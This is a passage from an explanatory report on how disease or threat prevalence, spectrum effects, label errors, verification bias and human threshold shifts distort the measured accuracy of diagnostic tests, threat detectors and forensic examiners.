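Murad and colleagues ranked the studies in each meta-analysis by prevalence and divided them into quarters. They estimated how the odds of a correct result changed from the lowest quarter to the others, adjusting for medical specialty, type of test, setting and risk of bias. They also repeated the analysis with fixed bands of prevalence instead of quarters. If a test has a sensitivity of 80%, the odds that it flags a sick person are 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.47 raises those odds to 5.88 to 1, a sensitivity of about 85%.

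| Prevalence in the study | Sensitivity, by quarter | Specificity, by quarter | Sensitivity, by fixed band | Specificity, by fixed band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter, or up to 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second quarter, or 26–50% | 1.17 | 0.74 | 1.38 | 0.65 |
| Third quarter, or 51–75% | 1.32 | 0.65 | 1.60 | 0.42 |
| Highest quarter, or above 75% | 1.47 | 0.47 | 1.98 | 0.28 |

Tests caught a larger share of sick people at each higher level of prevalence, but they also wrongly flagged a larger share of healthy ones. With this many studies, chance is not a plausible explanation.

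The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A second model, which treated prevalence as continuous, implies that a rise of ten percentage points roughly halves the odds of a correct negative result. In the main analysis, the odds fall by that much only between the lowest and highest quarters of prevalence. The second model showed no clear association for tests in neurology and psychiatry.

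Leeflang, Rutjes and others published a smaller reanalysis of 23 meta-analyses in 2013. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, report that about one in three of these showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by between 0.1 and 0.5 points for each point of prevalence. Both analyses therefore found lower specificity where disease is more common, but the 2013 reanalysis, unlike the larger one, found no consistent pattern for sensitivity. Murad and colleagues suspect that it was too small to detect one. For rare threats, the finding on specificity matters more, because precision at a low base rate depends far more on false positives than on sensitivity.

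Prevalence itself can't change either error rate, since adding more people of the same kind leaves both the same, so something else must vary with it. In *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig divide the possible causes into real differences and artifacts of study design. The real differences are in how ill the patients are, which earlier tests determine who enters the study, and what the people reading the results expect. The artifacts come from excluding patients who are hard to classify, confirming the true condition of only some patients, and using a method of confirmation that is sometimes wrong.

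Whether the difference is real or an artifact matters to anyone buying a detector. A real difference means the detector will behave differently in a new place, while an artifact means the published error rates were wrong even where the researchers measured them.

### Cases close to the line

A *spectrum effect* is a change in a test's error rates caused by a change in the mix of easy and hard cases. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* describes this effect in a dipstick test for urinary tract infections. Among 107 patients whose chance of infection was above 50% before the test, the dipstick detected 92% of infections. Among 259 patients with a lower chance, it detected 56%, though that estimate has a very wide margin of error.

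In 1997, Brenner and Gefeller gave a general reason to expect such shifts. Many diseases are defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale. A person has diabetes, for instance, if their fasting blood glucose is 7.0 millimoles per liter or more. Every measurement contains error, so a person whose true level is 7.1 may well get a reading of 6.9, while a person at 12 almost never gets a reading below 7. Mistakes are therefore most common near the cutoff, and a test's error rates depend on how many of the people tested are close to it.

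Suppose a test flags 1% of people far below the line, 30% of those just below it, 70% of those just above it and 99% of those far above it. Doctors give the test to 1,000 people from the general population and 1,000 patients they already suspect of having the disease.

| | Share the test flags | General population | Suspected patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the line | 1% | 900 | 200 |
| Just below the line | 30% | 80 | 300 |
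| Just above the line | 70% | 15 | 250 |
| Far above the line | 99% | 5 | 250 |
| **Prevalence** | | 2% | 50% |
| **Sensitivity** | | 77% | 85% |
| **False positive rate** | | 3.4% | 18% |

The test is equally likely to flag the same kind of person in either group. But most sick people in the general population are just above the threshold for disease, so the test misses a larger share of them than of the sick suspected patients. Most healthy people in the general population are far below the threshold, so the test wrongly flags few of them. More than half of the healthy suspected patients are borderline, so it wrongly flags a larger share of them. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 23 in the general population and 4.6 among the suspected patients.

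Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated the same mechanism by shifting the whole population up or down the scale. As prevalence fell, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, by as much as 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold. How people were distributed along the scale also mattered. When 20% of people had the disease, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% if the population formed a single bell curve, but 98% and 99% if the sick and the healthy formed two separate humps with few people between them.

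Of the 92 systematic reviews that supplied Murad and colleagues with data, only 14 discussed the spectrum effect as a possible influence on accuracy, and only seven compared results at different levels of prevalence.

### Referral

Patients usually reach a hospital clinic because a general practitioner has examined them and found something worrying. Referral raises the prevalence of disease in the clinic and removes the people who are easiest to recognize as healthy. Usher-Smith and colleagues therefore expect a test developed among hospital patients to have lower sensitivity and higher specificity when general practitioners use it for screening.

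*Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires* examines questionnaires that detect somatic symptom disorder, in which physical symptoms cause excessive distress. Earlier researchers had recommended two sets of cut-offs, both from settings where the disorder was common. Among unselected primary care patients, the first set flagged 9% and the second 23%. The published sensitivity and specificity for the first set were incompatible with these results, and those for the second were only partly compatible.

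Security systems also have referral filters. If a simple rule selects suspicious logins and a second program examines only those, the second program never receives the routine logins that would be easiest to dismiss. Its false positive rate on the selected logins would probably overestimate its rate on the whole stream. If a company placed a program tested on the whole stream behind such a rule, its false positive rate would probably be higher than the developer measured.

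### When the labels are wrong

To measure a test's errors, researchers need to know who has the disease. They find out with a *reference standard*, a method such as a biopsy or an expert's diagnosis that they treat as correct. When the reference standard is wrong, researchers sometimes count its error as the test's.

Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, works through an example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. The test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and the reference standard is right 90% of the time for both groups. The reference standard correctly labels 90 of the 100 positive cases, but it also labels 90 of the 900 negative cases as positive. If its mistakes are unrelated to the test's, the test flags 72 of the 90 correctly labeled positives and 18 of the 90 mislabeled negatives. The test's sensitivity therefore appears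 to be 90 out of 180, or 50%, and its specificity appears to be 79%.

The same calculation works for any base rate. Let *r* and *q* be the sensitivity and specificity of the reference standard, with π, *s* and *f* as in the precision formula. In a form equivalent to one that Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives, the sensitivity that researchers would measure is

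$$s_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\pi r s + (1-\pi)(1-q) f}{\pi r + (1-\pi)(1-q)}$$

Foody's test has a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% at every prevalence. As prevalence rises from 10% to 50% and then 90%, however, measured sensitivity rises from 50% to 74% and then 79%, while measured specificity falls from 79% to 74% and then 50%. Murad and colleagues found changes in the same direction, so imperfect reference standards may account for part of their result.

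Labeling errors severely distort the measured sensitivity and base rate when threats are rare. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% is tested on 100,000 cases, 100 of which are threats. If the people who label the cases are right 99% of the time, they label 99 of the threats correctly but also label 999 benign cases as threats. The detector correctly ignores almost all of those 999, but each one it ignores counts as a miss. Its measured sensitivity is about 9%, and the base rate appears to be 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

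Sherwin gives formulas that recover the true rates when researchers know how accurate the reference standard is. In his example, a reference standard with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85% makes a test appear to have a sensitivity of 76%, and the correction raises this to 91%. For rare threats, such a correction would require knowing the labelers' accuracy very precisely. In the example with 100,000 cases, changing the labelers' specificity by a tenth of a percentage point adds or removes about 100 false threats, as many as there are real ones.

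Both the formula and the correction assume that the detector and the reference standard make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to be wrong about the same cases, the detector looks better than it is. In Foody's example of shared errors, measured sensitivity was 94%, and precision appeared to be 65% when it was really 31%. Foody warns that errors are likely to be related when both methods depend on the same phenomenon or process. For example, errors would probably be related if a person labeled blurry footage from the same camera that feeds the detector.

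### Checking only the alarms

Researchers often check some cases more thoroughly than others. If a biopsy is unpleasant or risky, doctors perform it mainly on people who tested positive, so they discover few of the cases the test missed. This distortion is called *verification bias*.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer.

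| Scan | Biopsy finds cancer | Biopsy finds no cancer | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

The scan was abnormal in 100 people and normal in 400. Three quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and was normal in 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%. If the people who had biopsies are representative of their groups, about 67 of the people with abnormal scans have cancer, and so do 50 of those with normal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%, and its specificity is 91%.

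The correction depends heavily on the few misses that the biopsies find. If they had found two cancers instead of five among the 40 people with normal scans, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had a biopsy. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the corrected estimates mostly ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, about as wide a spread as a study of 100 people would give.

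Prostate cancer screening often uses a blood test for a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Hoffman, Gilliland and colleagues (2002), in *Prostate-specific antigen testing accuracy in community practice*, linked the PSA results of 41,261 men in Albuquerque to biopsy records. Only 2,620 of the men had a biopsy within a year of the test, and those at or above the usual cutoff of 4 nanograms per milliliter were 15 times as likely to have had one as the others. Among the men with biopsies, that cutoff had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 33%.

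In *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, Ankerst, Chi and colleagues used data from a cancer prevention trial that recommended a biopsy at the end for every man without a cancer diagnosis, whatever his PSA. About 65% of the 8,575 men in their analysis had at least one biopsy. A PSA cutoff of 4.1 had a sensitivity of 20.5% and a specificity of 93.8%.

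Verification bias probably explains only part of this gap. The trial admitted only men whose initial PSA was 3.0 or lower, which excluded many whose cancers the test would have caught most easily. The AUROC was nearly the same in the two studies, 0.67 in Albuquerque and 0.68 in the trial, so comparing that figure alone would not have revealed the difference.

The Albuquerque data also show a spectrum effect within a single study. Sensitivity rose from 75% among men in their forties to 90% among men aged 70 and over, while specificity fell from 55% to 27%.

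The same bias occurs outside traditional medical testing. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* examines the research behind a procedure police officers use to judge whether someone is under the influence of drugs. In two of the three studies, researchers ran toxicology tests only on people the officers had already judged to be impaired. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of ways to assess thyroid lumps, reports that verification bias was the most common bias in the studies it covers, because laboratories generally confirmed the diagnosis only for lumps that surgeons had removed. According to the review, AI models trained and tested on surgical patients are likely to do worse among ordinary patients, among whom cancer is less common.

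Security teams rarely investigate cases that set off no alarm. In the example with 100 threats, a team that checks only alarms finds the 90 threats the detector caught and none of the ten it missed, so sensitivity appears to be 100%. Auditing a small sample of the cases without alarms may not help much, because the sample may contain no missed threats.

### What the correction is worth at 1 in 1,000

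Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in the low-prevalence studies of a meta-analysis. We can use the odds ratios that Murad and colleagues found to predict the rates researchers would measure where the disease is more common. The table below applies each set of rates to 100,000 cases, 100 of them real.

| Source of the error rates | Sensitivity | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
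|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of prevalence | 80% | 10% | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| Highest quarter of prevalence | 85% | 19% | 85 | about 19,100 | 0.4% |
| Studies with prevalence above 75% | 89% | 28% | 89 | about 28,400 | 0.3% |

The rates from the highest quarter give an expected precision of about 0.4%. Correcting for the shift halves the false alarms and roughly doubles precision to 0.8%, which still leaves about 125 false alarms for each true alarm. If the published rates came from studies with a prevalence above 75%, the correction multiplies precision by about two and a half. Even the tenfold change in likelihood ratio in Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulation would raise a precision of 0.4% to only about 4%.

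These figures are rough. Murad and colleagues set the quarters separately within each meta-analysis, so the lowest quarter includes studies with a prevalence of up to 80%, and the highest includes some with a prevalence as low as 0.13%. The fixed bands avoid this problem, but the lowest one covers everything up to 25%. In half of the meta-analyses, the median prevalence was between 12% and 41%, so a base rate of 1 in 1,000 is far below most of the data. The odds ratios also average over many kinds of medical test, and a single test's error rates can shift much more. In the 2013 reanalysis, some changes reached 40 percentage points.

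### Harmless look-alikes

In the medical studies, specificity is usually higher where disease is rare. A threat detector might likewise have a lower false alarm rate in the field than in testing if the benign cases in the test set were harder to classify than those in the field. Patients without the disease are harder to classify in a specialist clinic than in the general population. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that conditions very close to the target disease cause false positives. For example, B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure, can also rise in patients with kidney failure or high blood pressure in the lungs, and a clinic sees more of these patients than a general screening program does.

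Test sets for security detectors can have the opposite fault, because a developer who needs benign cases may collect whatever is easy to find, such as hours of footage of empty corridors. People in real schools and stations carry umbrellas, power tools and toy guns. These objects can cause false alarms in a gun detector, as kidney failure can in the heart test, but the test set may contain few of them.

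A case-control study has the same weakness. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a test for bacterial infection that researchers evaluate on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopedic clinic. In that study, the test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%. In the general population, where infections are milder and other illnesses cause similar symptoms, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. At a base rate of 10%, precision is 78% with the study's figures and 50% with the general population's. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it falls from 3.1% to 0.9%. The average shift that Murad and colleagues found doesn't cover case-control studies, which they excluded.

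A detector's overall false positive rate is an average over its easy and hard benign cases. Suppose a gun detector wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary scenes and 10% of scenes where someone holds a gun-shaped object. If 1% of the benign scenes in the test set contain such an object, the false positive rate is 0.2%. If 10% of the benign scenes in the field contain one, the rate rises to 1.1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a sensitivity of 90%, precision drops from 31% to 8%, although the detector and the base rate are the same.

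A developer who deliberately fills the test set with umbrellas and toy guns would make the opposite error and overestimate how often the detector gives false alarms in the field. Whether the false positive rate rises or falls outside the laboratory depends on which harmless things the detector sees, so the base rate alone isn't enough to predict it.

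## Do people judge differently when they expect to find a threat?

People usually supply the labels used to measure a detector's error rates, and wrong labels distort those rates. People also review the alarms once a detector is in use. In both jobs they apply a threshold, as software does, for how suspicious a case must look before it counts as a threat, and that threshold shifts with what they expect to find. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people search X-ray images or compare fingerprints and fired bullets.

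### Missing what is rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a target object. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when 1% did, as Fleck and Mitroff (2007) recount in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe's group later repeated the test with guns and knives in simulated baggage X-rays. The miss rate again rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, according to Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*.

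Laboratory volunteers have little training and little at stake, so in 2013 Wolfe and other colleagues tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners during their final evaluation. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half of the simulated bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. They also did better on rare threats just after a block of bags in which threats were common and the computer told them whether each answer was right.

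Experienced specialists show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, knowing it was an experiment, they missed 12%. Motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, since the radiologists should have tried at least as hard when they thought they were screening real patients. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals also failed to detect fake IDs when these were rare.

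The effect also applies to particular kinds of threat. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) used millions of trials from a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those items 27% of the times they appeared, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each halving of the frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points.

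About half of the bags in the game contained something illegal, Medical Xpress (2013) reports, so the players had no reason to expect a harmless bag. They seem to have adjusted to each item separately. People playing a phone game are not screeners, and some of the rare items may have been harder to recognize for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that someone who labels handguns all day could overlook an unusual weapon even though threats are common in the footage.

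### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

When targets are rare, people might become worse at telling them from other objects, which would lower d′, the distance between the two bell curves. Or they might demand more evidence before reporting a target. Fleck and Mitroff's data support the second explanation. They asked volunteers to look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and told them before each block how common tools would be. The table shows the results for ten of the volunteers. The last two columns are calculated from the miss and false alarm rates, assuming both bell curves have the same width.

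| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 3.2 |

The volunteers separated tools from other objects equally well in every block, but they required more evidence as tools became rarer. The close agreement in d′ is partly luck, because no block produced more than about seven false alarms. The shift is sensible because, if misses and false alarms each remain as serious as before, the best threshold rises by about 1.0 when the base rate falls from 50% to 2%. The volunteers raised theirs by about 0.8.

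A person who reviews a detector's alarms also works at a low base rate. If 8% of alarms are real, as in the example of a detector with 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 1%, the reviewer's base rate is close to the one in the middle row. If the reviewer missed 19% of the real threats among those alarms, the detector and reviewer together would catch 73% of all threats, compared with 90% for the detector alone.

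*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between a base rate of 1–30% and one near 50%. At the low base rate, people's thresholds for reporting a target were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large difference for a psychology experiment. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) hardly changed. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

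Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when researchers leave weak results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also dropped more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria because the publications gave too little data. The average may therefore be too high, though the missing results seem unlikely to cancel a shift of that size. Most of the low base rates were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%, the range where most threat detection takes place.

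People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed that a searcher has one threshold for deciding that an object is a target and another for giving up on the image. Eye-movement studies support the idea that searchers give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

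Fleck and Mitroff thought the misses had a more trivial cause. They argued that after hundreds of pictures without a target, people press the "absent" key out of habit and notice a target a moment too late. They let ten other volunteers press a key to reverse their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of tools as tools became rarer, much like the group in the table. After corrections, it missed 4%, 10% and 10%. If that holds generally, airports could solve much of the problem by letting screeners go back to the previous bag.

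Hasty key presses account for some of the misses. The rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but with only ten people, that result is too uncertain to show that the effect had vanished. Wolfe's group had already found that penalizing fast answers slowed people down without removing the misses. In 2009, the group reported that people often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct their answers.

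Wolfe and Van Wert also tested the opposite extreme, simulated bags of which 98% contained a target. False alarms rose, but people did not answer "present" any faster, according to their summary, reproduced in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). People pressing the key out of habit should have become faster, so the finding supports a shift in the threshold for answering "present". *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly found the effect hard to reduce (probe trials are planted test targets).

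### When fewer threats make more things look threatening

In some experiments, people become less strict as targets become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue ones gradually rarer for some students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier rejected. Students who saw a steady share of blue dots didn't change how they judged them.

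Levari and colleagues then used 800 computer-generated faces that ranged from harmless to threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, participants judged more of the neutral ones to be threats. In another study, participants acted as an ethics board and reviewed 240 proposals for experiments. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. With the dots, the effect survived a warning that blue would become rarer, an instruction to be consistent and a payment for consistency.

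Lyu and colleagues found that feedback largely determines which way the threshold moves. They repeated the dot experiment online and cut the share of blue dots abruptly from 50% to 10%. People who were told after every dot whether they were right became less likely to call a given dot blue once blue was rare, while people who got no feedback became more likely to. d′ stayed about the same in both conditions.

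Lyu and colleagues suggest that people adjust their judgments to what they can observe. Without feedback, someone notices only that they have been saying "no" a lot, and may compensate by saying "yes" more often. With feedback, the same person learns that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and becomes stricter. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had first worked with feedback kept their strict threshold afterward and did not widen their category. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), a large online experiment with images of skin lesions, a block of rare cases with feedback also made people stricter in the next block.

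The widening is weaker when people have to search a whole image. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of the displays. When Ts were rare, 106 participants who received feedback missed more of them, while another 98 who received none did not miss more but gave more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues, in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), found that feedback made both experts and novices less willing to call a blood cell cancerous when such cells were rare. Without feedback, neither group's judgments changed significantly.

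Across their whole collection, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image went with a much larger shift toward strictness. They conclude that laboratory studies may overstate the low-prevalence effect for jobs without immediate feedback. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and their volunteers' misses still tripled. The radiologists also missed more cancers in ordinary practice, where immediate feedback is rare.

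People who label training data for detectors usually get no feedback, and they often judge one short clip or log entry at a time, as Levari's participants did. If threats become rarer in the material, these labelers might begin to mark ambiguous cases as threats. People who watch long stretches of footage are searching for threats, and they would be more likely to miss a rare one. Alarm reviewers generally learn whether an alarm was real if they pass it on, but may hear nothing if they dismiss it. Since most alarms are false, the reviewers mainly learn about false alarms they passed on, which should make them stricter about passing on others. These studies did not test labelers or alarm reviewers directly.

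Software trained on examples in which one category becomes rare doesn't necessarily shift its judgments as people without feedback do. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a small neural network on a sequence of examples that began balanced and then became 90% one category. On an unbalanced test, it recognized all of the common cases but only 61% of the rare ones, whereas people without feedback tend to overreport the rare category. A system that combines human labels with a model trained on them could therefore make both kinds of error.

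### Fingerprints when most pairs match

Forensic examiners face the opposite expectation if the police mostly send them prints from people who already look guilty. Growns and Kukucka (2021), in *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, asked 287 people to judge 100 pairs of prints, of which 10%, 50% or 90% came from the same finger. Half of the participants learned after each pair whether they were right. This group missed more matches when matches were rare and reported more false matches when matches were common. Their threshold for calling a match changed far more than their ability to tell the pairs apart. Participants who got no feedback showed neither effect.

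A 2022 follow-up by Growns and other colleagues compared forensic science trainees with untrained people. Both groups made more false matches when 90% of the pairs matched than when half did, and a structured method of comparing features didn't prevent the increase.

Neither experiment tested working examiners, who are much more accurate than novices, as a forensic psychologist explains in Prolific's *What does the low prevalence effect mean for forensic science*. The 2021 effect appeared only with feedback, and examiners rarely learn the truth about a case right after judging it. They may still get some feedback, such as hearing that a colleague agreed or that the suspect was convicted, but it would mostly confirm matches, whether or not the matches were correct.

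### How a small shift weakens a match

An examiner who compares a crime-scene print with a suspect's print usually reports an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. The examiner decides by eye how much similarity is enough. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (Thompson, 2023) models this decision with two bell curves fitted to a large accuracy study of fingerprint examiners by Ulery and colleagues. Similarity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for prints from different fingers, and a mean of 3.52 and a standard deviation of 1.54 for prints from the same finger. The examiners in the study reported an identification when similarity exceeded 2.97 and an exclusion when it fell below 1.21.

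Thompson puts the likelihood ratio of a reported identification at about 500 when the upper threshold is 2.97. Lowering the threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation cuts the ratio by about half. At a threshold of 2.0, the examiner identifies 88% of the same-finger pairs and 2.2% of the different-finger pairs, and the ratio is 38.7. These figures are approximate, since calculating directly from the fitted curves gives about 430 and 37, but the ratio falls roughly twelvefold either way.

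The ratio falls because the two rates start from different levels. Most same-finger pairs already pass the strict threshold, so lowering it can add only a few more. Hardly any different-finger pairs pass it, so the same change multiplies the number that pass many times.

How much the change matters depends on how likely the suspect was to be the source beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a reported identification is right.

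| Identification threshold | Likelihood ratio | Right if 1 in 2 suspects is the source | Right if 1 in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | about 500 | 99.8% | 33% |
| 2.75 | about 250 | 99.6% | 20% |
| 2.0 | 38.7 | 97.5% | 4% |

If the police already have good reason to suspect someone, the lower threshold hardly changes the result. If they found the person only by searching a large file of prints, the prior odds may be close to those in the last column, where a match reported at the lower threshold is almost always wrong.

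### Evidence that counts twice

What an examiner hears about a case might lower their threshold. Thompson borrows a distinction from the US National Commission on Forensic Science. Information is *task-relevant* if it changes how probable the observed similarity would be for prints from the same finger or from different fingers, and *task-irrelevant* if it doesn't. An examiner should know, for instance, that a print came from a curved surface, because the curve may have distorted it. A confession is task-irrelevant because it makes guilt more likely but doesn't change how similar two prints from different people would look.

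Forensic scientists call the influence of such information *contextual bias*, and Thompson cites considerable research showing that it changes examiners' decisions. Examiners may not notice it. For example, an examiner who is unsure whether two similar prints match and then hears that the suspect has confessed might reasonably feel that an identification is now the safer answer.

The jury then hears about the confession and the identification as if they were separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the odds of guilt before either are 1 to 100, and a confession is 20 times as likely from a guilty person as from an innocent one. After the confession, the odds are 20 to 100. If the jurors give the identification its usual likelihood ratio of 500, the odds become 100 to 1, or a 1% chance that the suspect is innocent. But if the confession led the examiner to lower the threshold to 2.0, the identification's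 likelihood ratio is only 38.7, and jurors who use 500 count part of the confession twice. With the lower ratio, the odds are about 7.7 to 1, and the chance of innocence is about 11%.

Thompson and others call this the *criminalist's paradox*. If most people who confess are guilty, an examiner who takes the confession into account will be right more often, but the court may reach the right verdict less often. Something similar could happen if a guard sees a detector's score beside the picture, decides partly because of the score that the picture shows a gun, and then treats the score and that decision as if they agreed independently.

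To see how this would affect verdicts, Thompson modeled a simplified legal system with an eyewitness, who picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones, and a fingerprint examiner. The court convicts if both identify the suspect, convicts half the time if the witness identifies the suspect and the print is inconclusive, and otherwise acquits. When the examiner's thresholds are close to those in the study by Ulery and colleagues, the court convicts 62.4% of the guilty and 1.6% of the innocent. Lowering both thresholds by one standard deviation raises those rates to 74.4% and 6.3%.

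The share of suspects who are guilty determines whether that trade is worthwhile. Thompson scored each correct verdict +1, each acquittal of a guilty person −1 and each conviction of an innocent person −10. The strictest thresholds he tried give the highest total when 10% of suspects are guilty, and the loosest do when 90% are. When half are guilty, the best thresholds are close to the ones the examiners used in the study.

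Some commentators defend examiners who use the context because it can make their decisions more accurate. Thompson's totals would support this defense if examiners could tell which suspects are probably guilty. He replies that examiners know only what police and prosecutors tell them, which may be incomplete or slanted, and that judging the whole case is the court's job. He also cites the legal scholar Edward Cheng, who argues that courts should keep the risk to each innocent person low even if that lowers total value somewhat. If Cheng is right, the share of guilty suspects hardly matters. Thompson thinks an examiner who does adjust the threshold should at least disclose it.

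Another remedy is to have examiners report a likelihood ratio and let others make the decision, as examiners in parts of Europe do. The examiner's own threshold then doesn't affect the decision. Critics object that no one has shown examiners' subjective ratios to be accurate.

### Firearms examiners and the inconclusive answer

Firearms examiners compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) tested examiners' accuracy for the FBI Laboratory. The 173 volunteers, working in 41 states, made 8,640 comparisons, half with bullets and half with cartridge cases. Each comparison set included one item of unknown origin and two from a known gun, and about a third of the sets were true matches. Examiners could answer with an identification, an elimination or one of three grades of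 inconclusive, or call an item unsuitable.

The estimated rate of false identifications was 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases. The rate of false eliminations was 2.87% for bullets and 1.87% for cartridge cases. However, most answers for non-matching sets were inconclusive. The table leaves out items that examiners called unsuitable and a few incomplete answers.

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
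|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching bullets | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| Non-matching bullets | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |
| Matching cartridge cases | 1,056 | 339 | 25 | 1,420 |
| Non-matching cartridge cases | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 | 2,835 |

Monson and colleagues count only wrong identifications and wrong eliminations as errors, but they keep inconclusive answers in the total. For non-matching bullets, that gives an error rate of 0.70% (20 out of 2,842). (Their headline rate of 0.656% also allows for differences between examiners.) Leaving out the inconclusive answers gives 2.0% (20 out of 981), and counting them as errors gives 66%. For cartridge cases, the three methods give 0.92%, 1.9% and 51%.

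Examiners can defend an inconclusive answer as honest, because some bullets carry too few marks for anyone to decide. Such an answer also implicates nobody. About 7% of the examiners worked under laboratory policies that barred some eliminations. But an examiner who answered "inconclusive" to every difficult pair would have a perfect record under Monson and colleagues' method, so that record would reveal little about how well the examiner would do if forced to decide.

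In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) tested 228 examiners, whose measured accuracy also depended on whether inconclusive answers were counted. More than 99% of conclusive answers were right, for both matching and non-matching pairs. With inconclusive answers included in the total, examiners correctly identified 93.4% of matching pairs but correctly eliminated only 63.5% of non-matching pairs. Inconclusive answers were about six times as common for non-matching pairs, so they are evidence against a match, though juries may take them as neutral.

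The grades of "inconclusive" can also mislead. In Monson and colleagues' test, one grade means that the marks agree to some extent but not enough for an identification, which sounds like weak support for a match. Examiners gave that answer for 9.0% of the matching bullets and 9.4% of the non-matching ones, so for bullets it did not support a match. For cartridge cases, it was about twice as common among matches as among non-matches.

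A court needs the likelihood ratio to weigh an identification, so inconclusive answers belong in the totals for both matching and non-matching pairs. With them included, the ratio was about 109 for bullets and 81 for cartridge cases. A third of the sets in the test matched, so about 98% of the identifications were right. If only 1 in 1,000 guns compared were the right one, the same ratios would mean that about 10% of bullet identifications and 8% of cartridge case identifications were right. The share of real submissions that match probably differs a great deal between guns found on a suspect and guns that turned up in a database search.

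### Volunteers who know about the test

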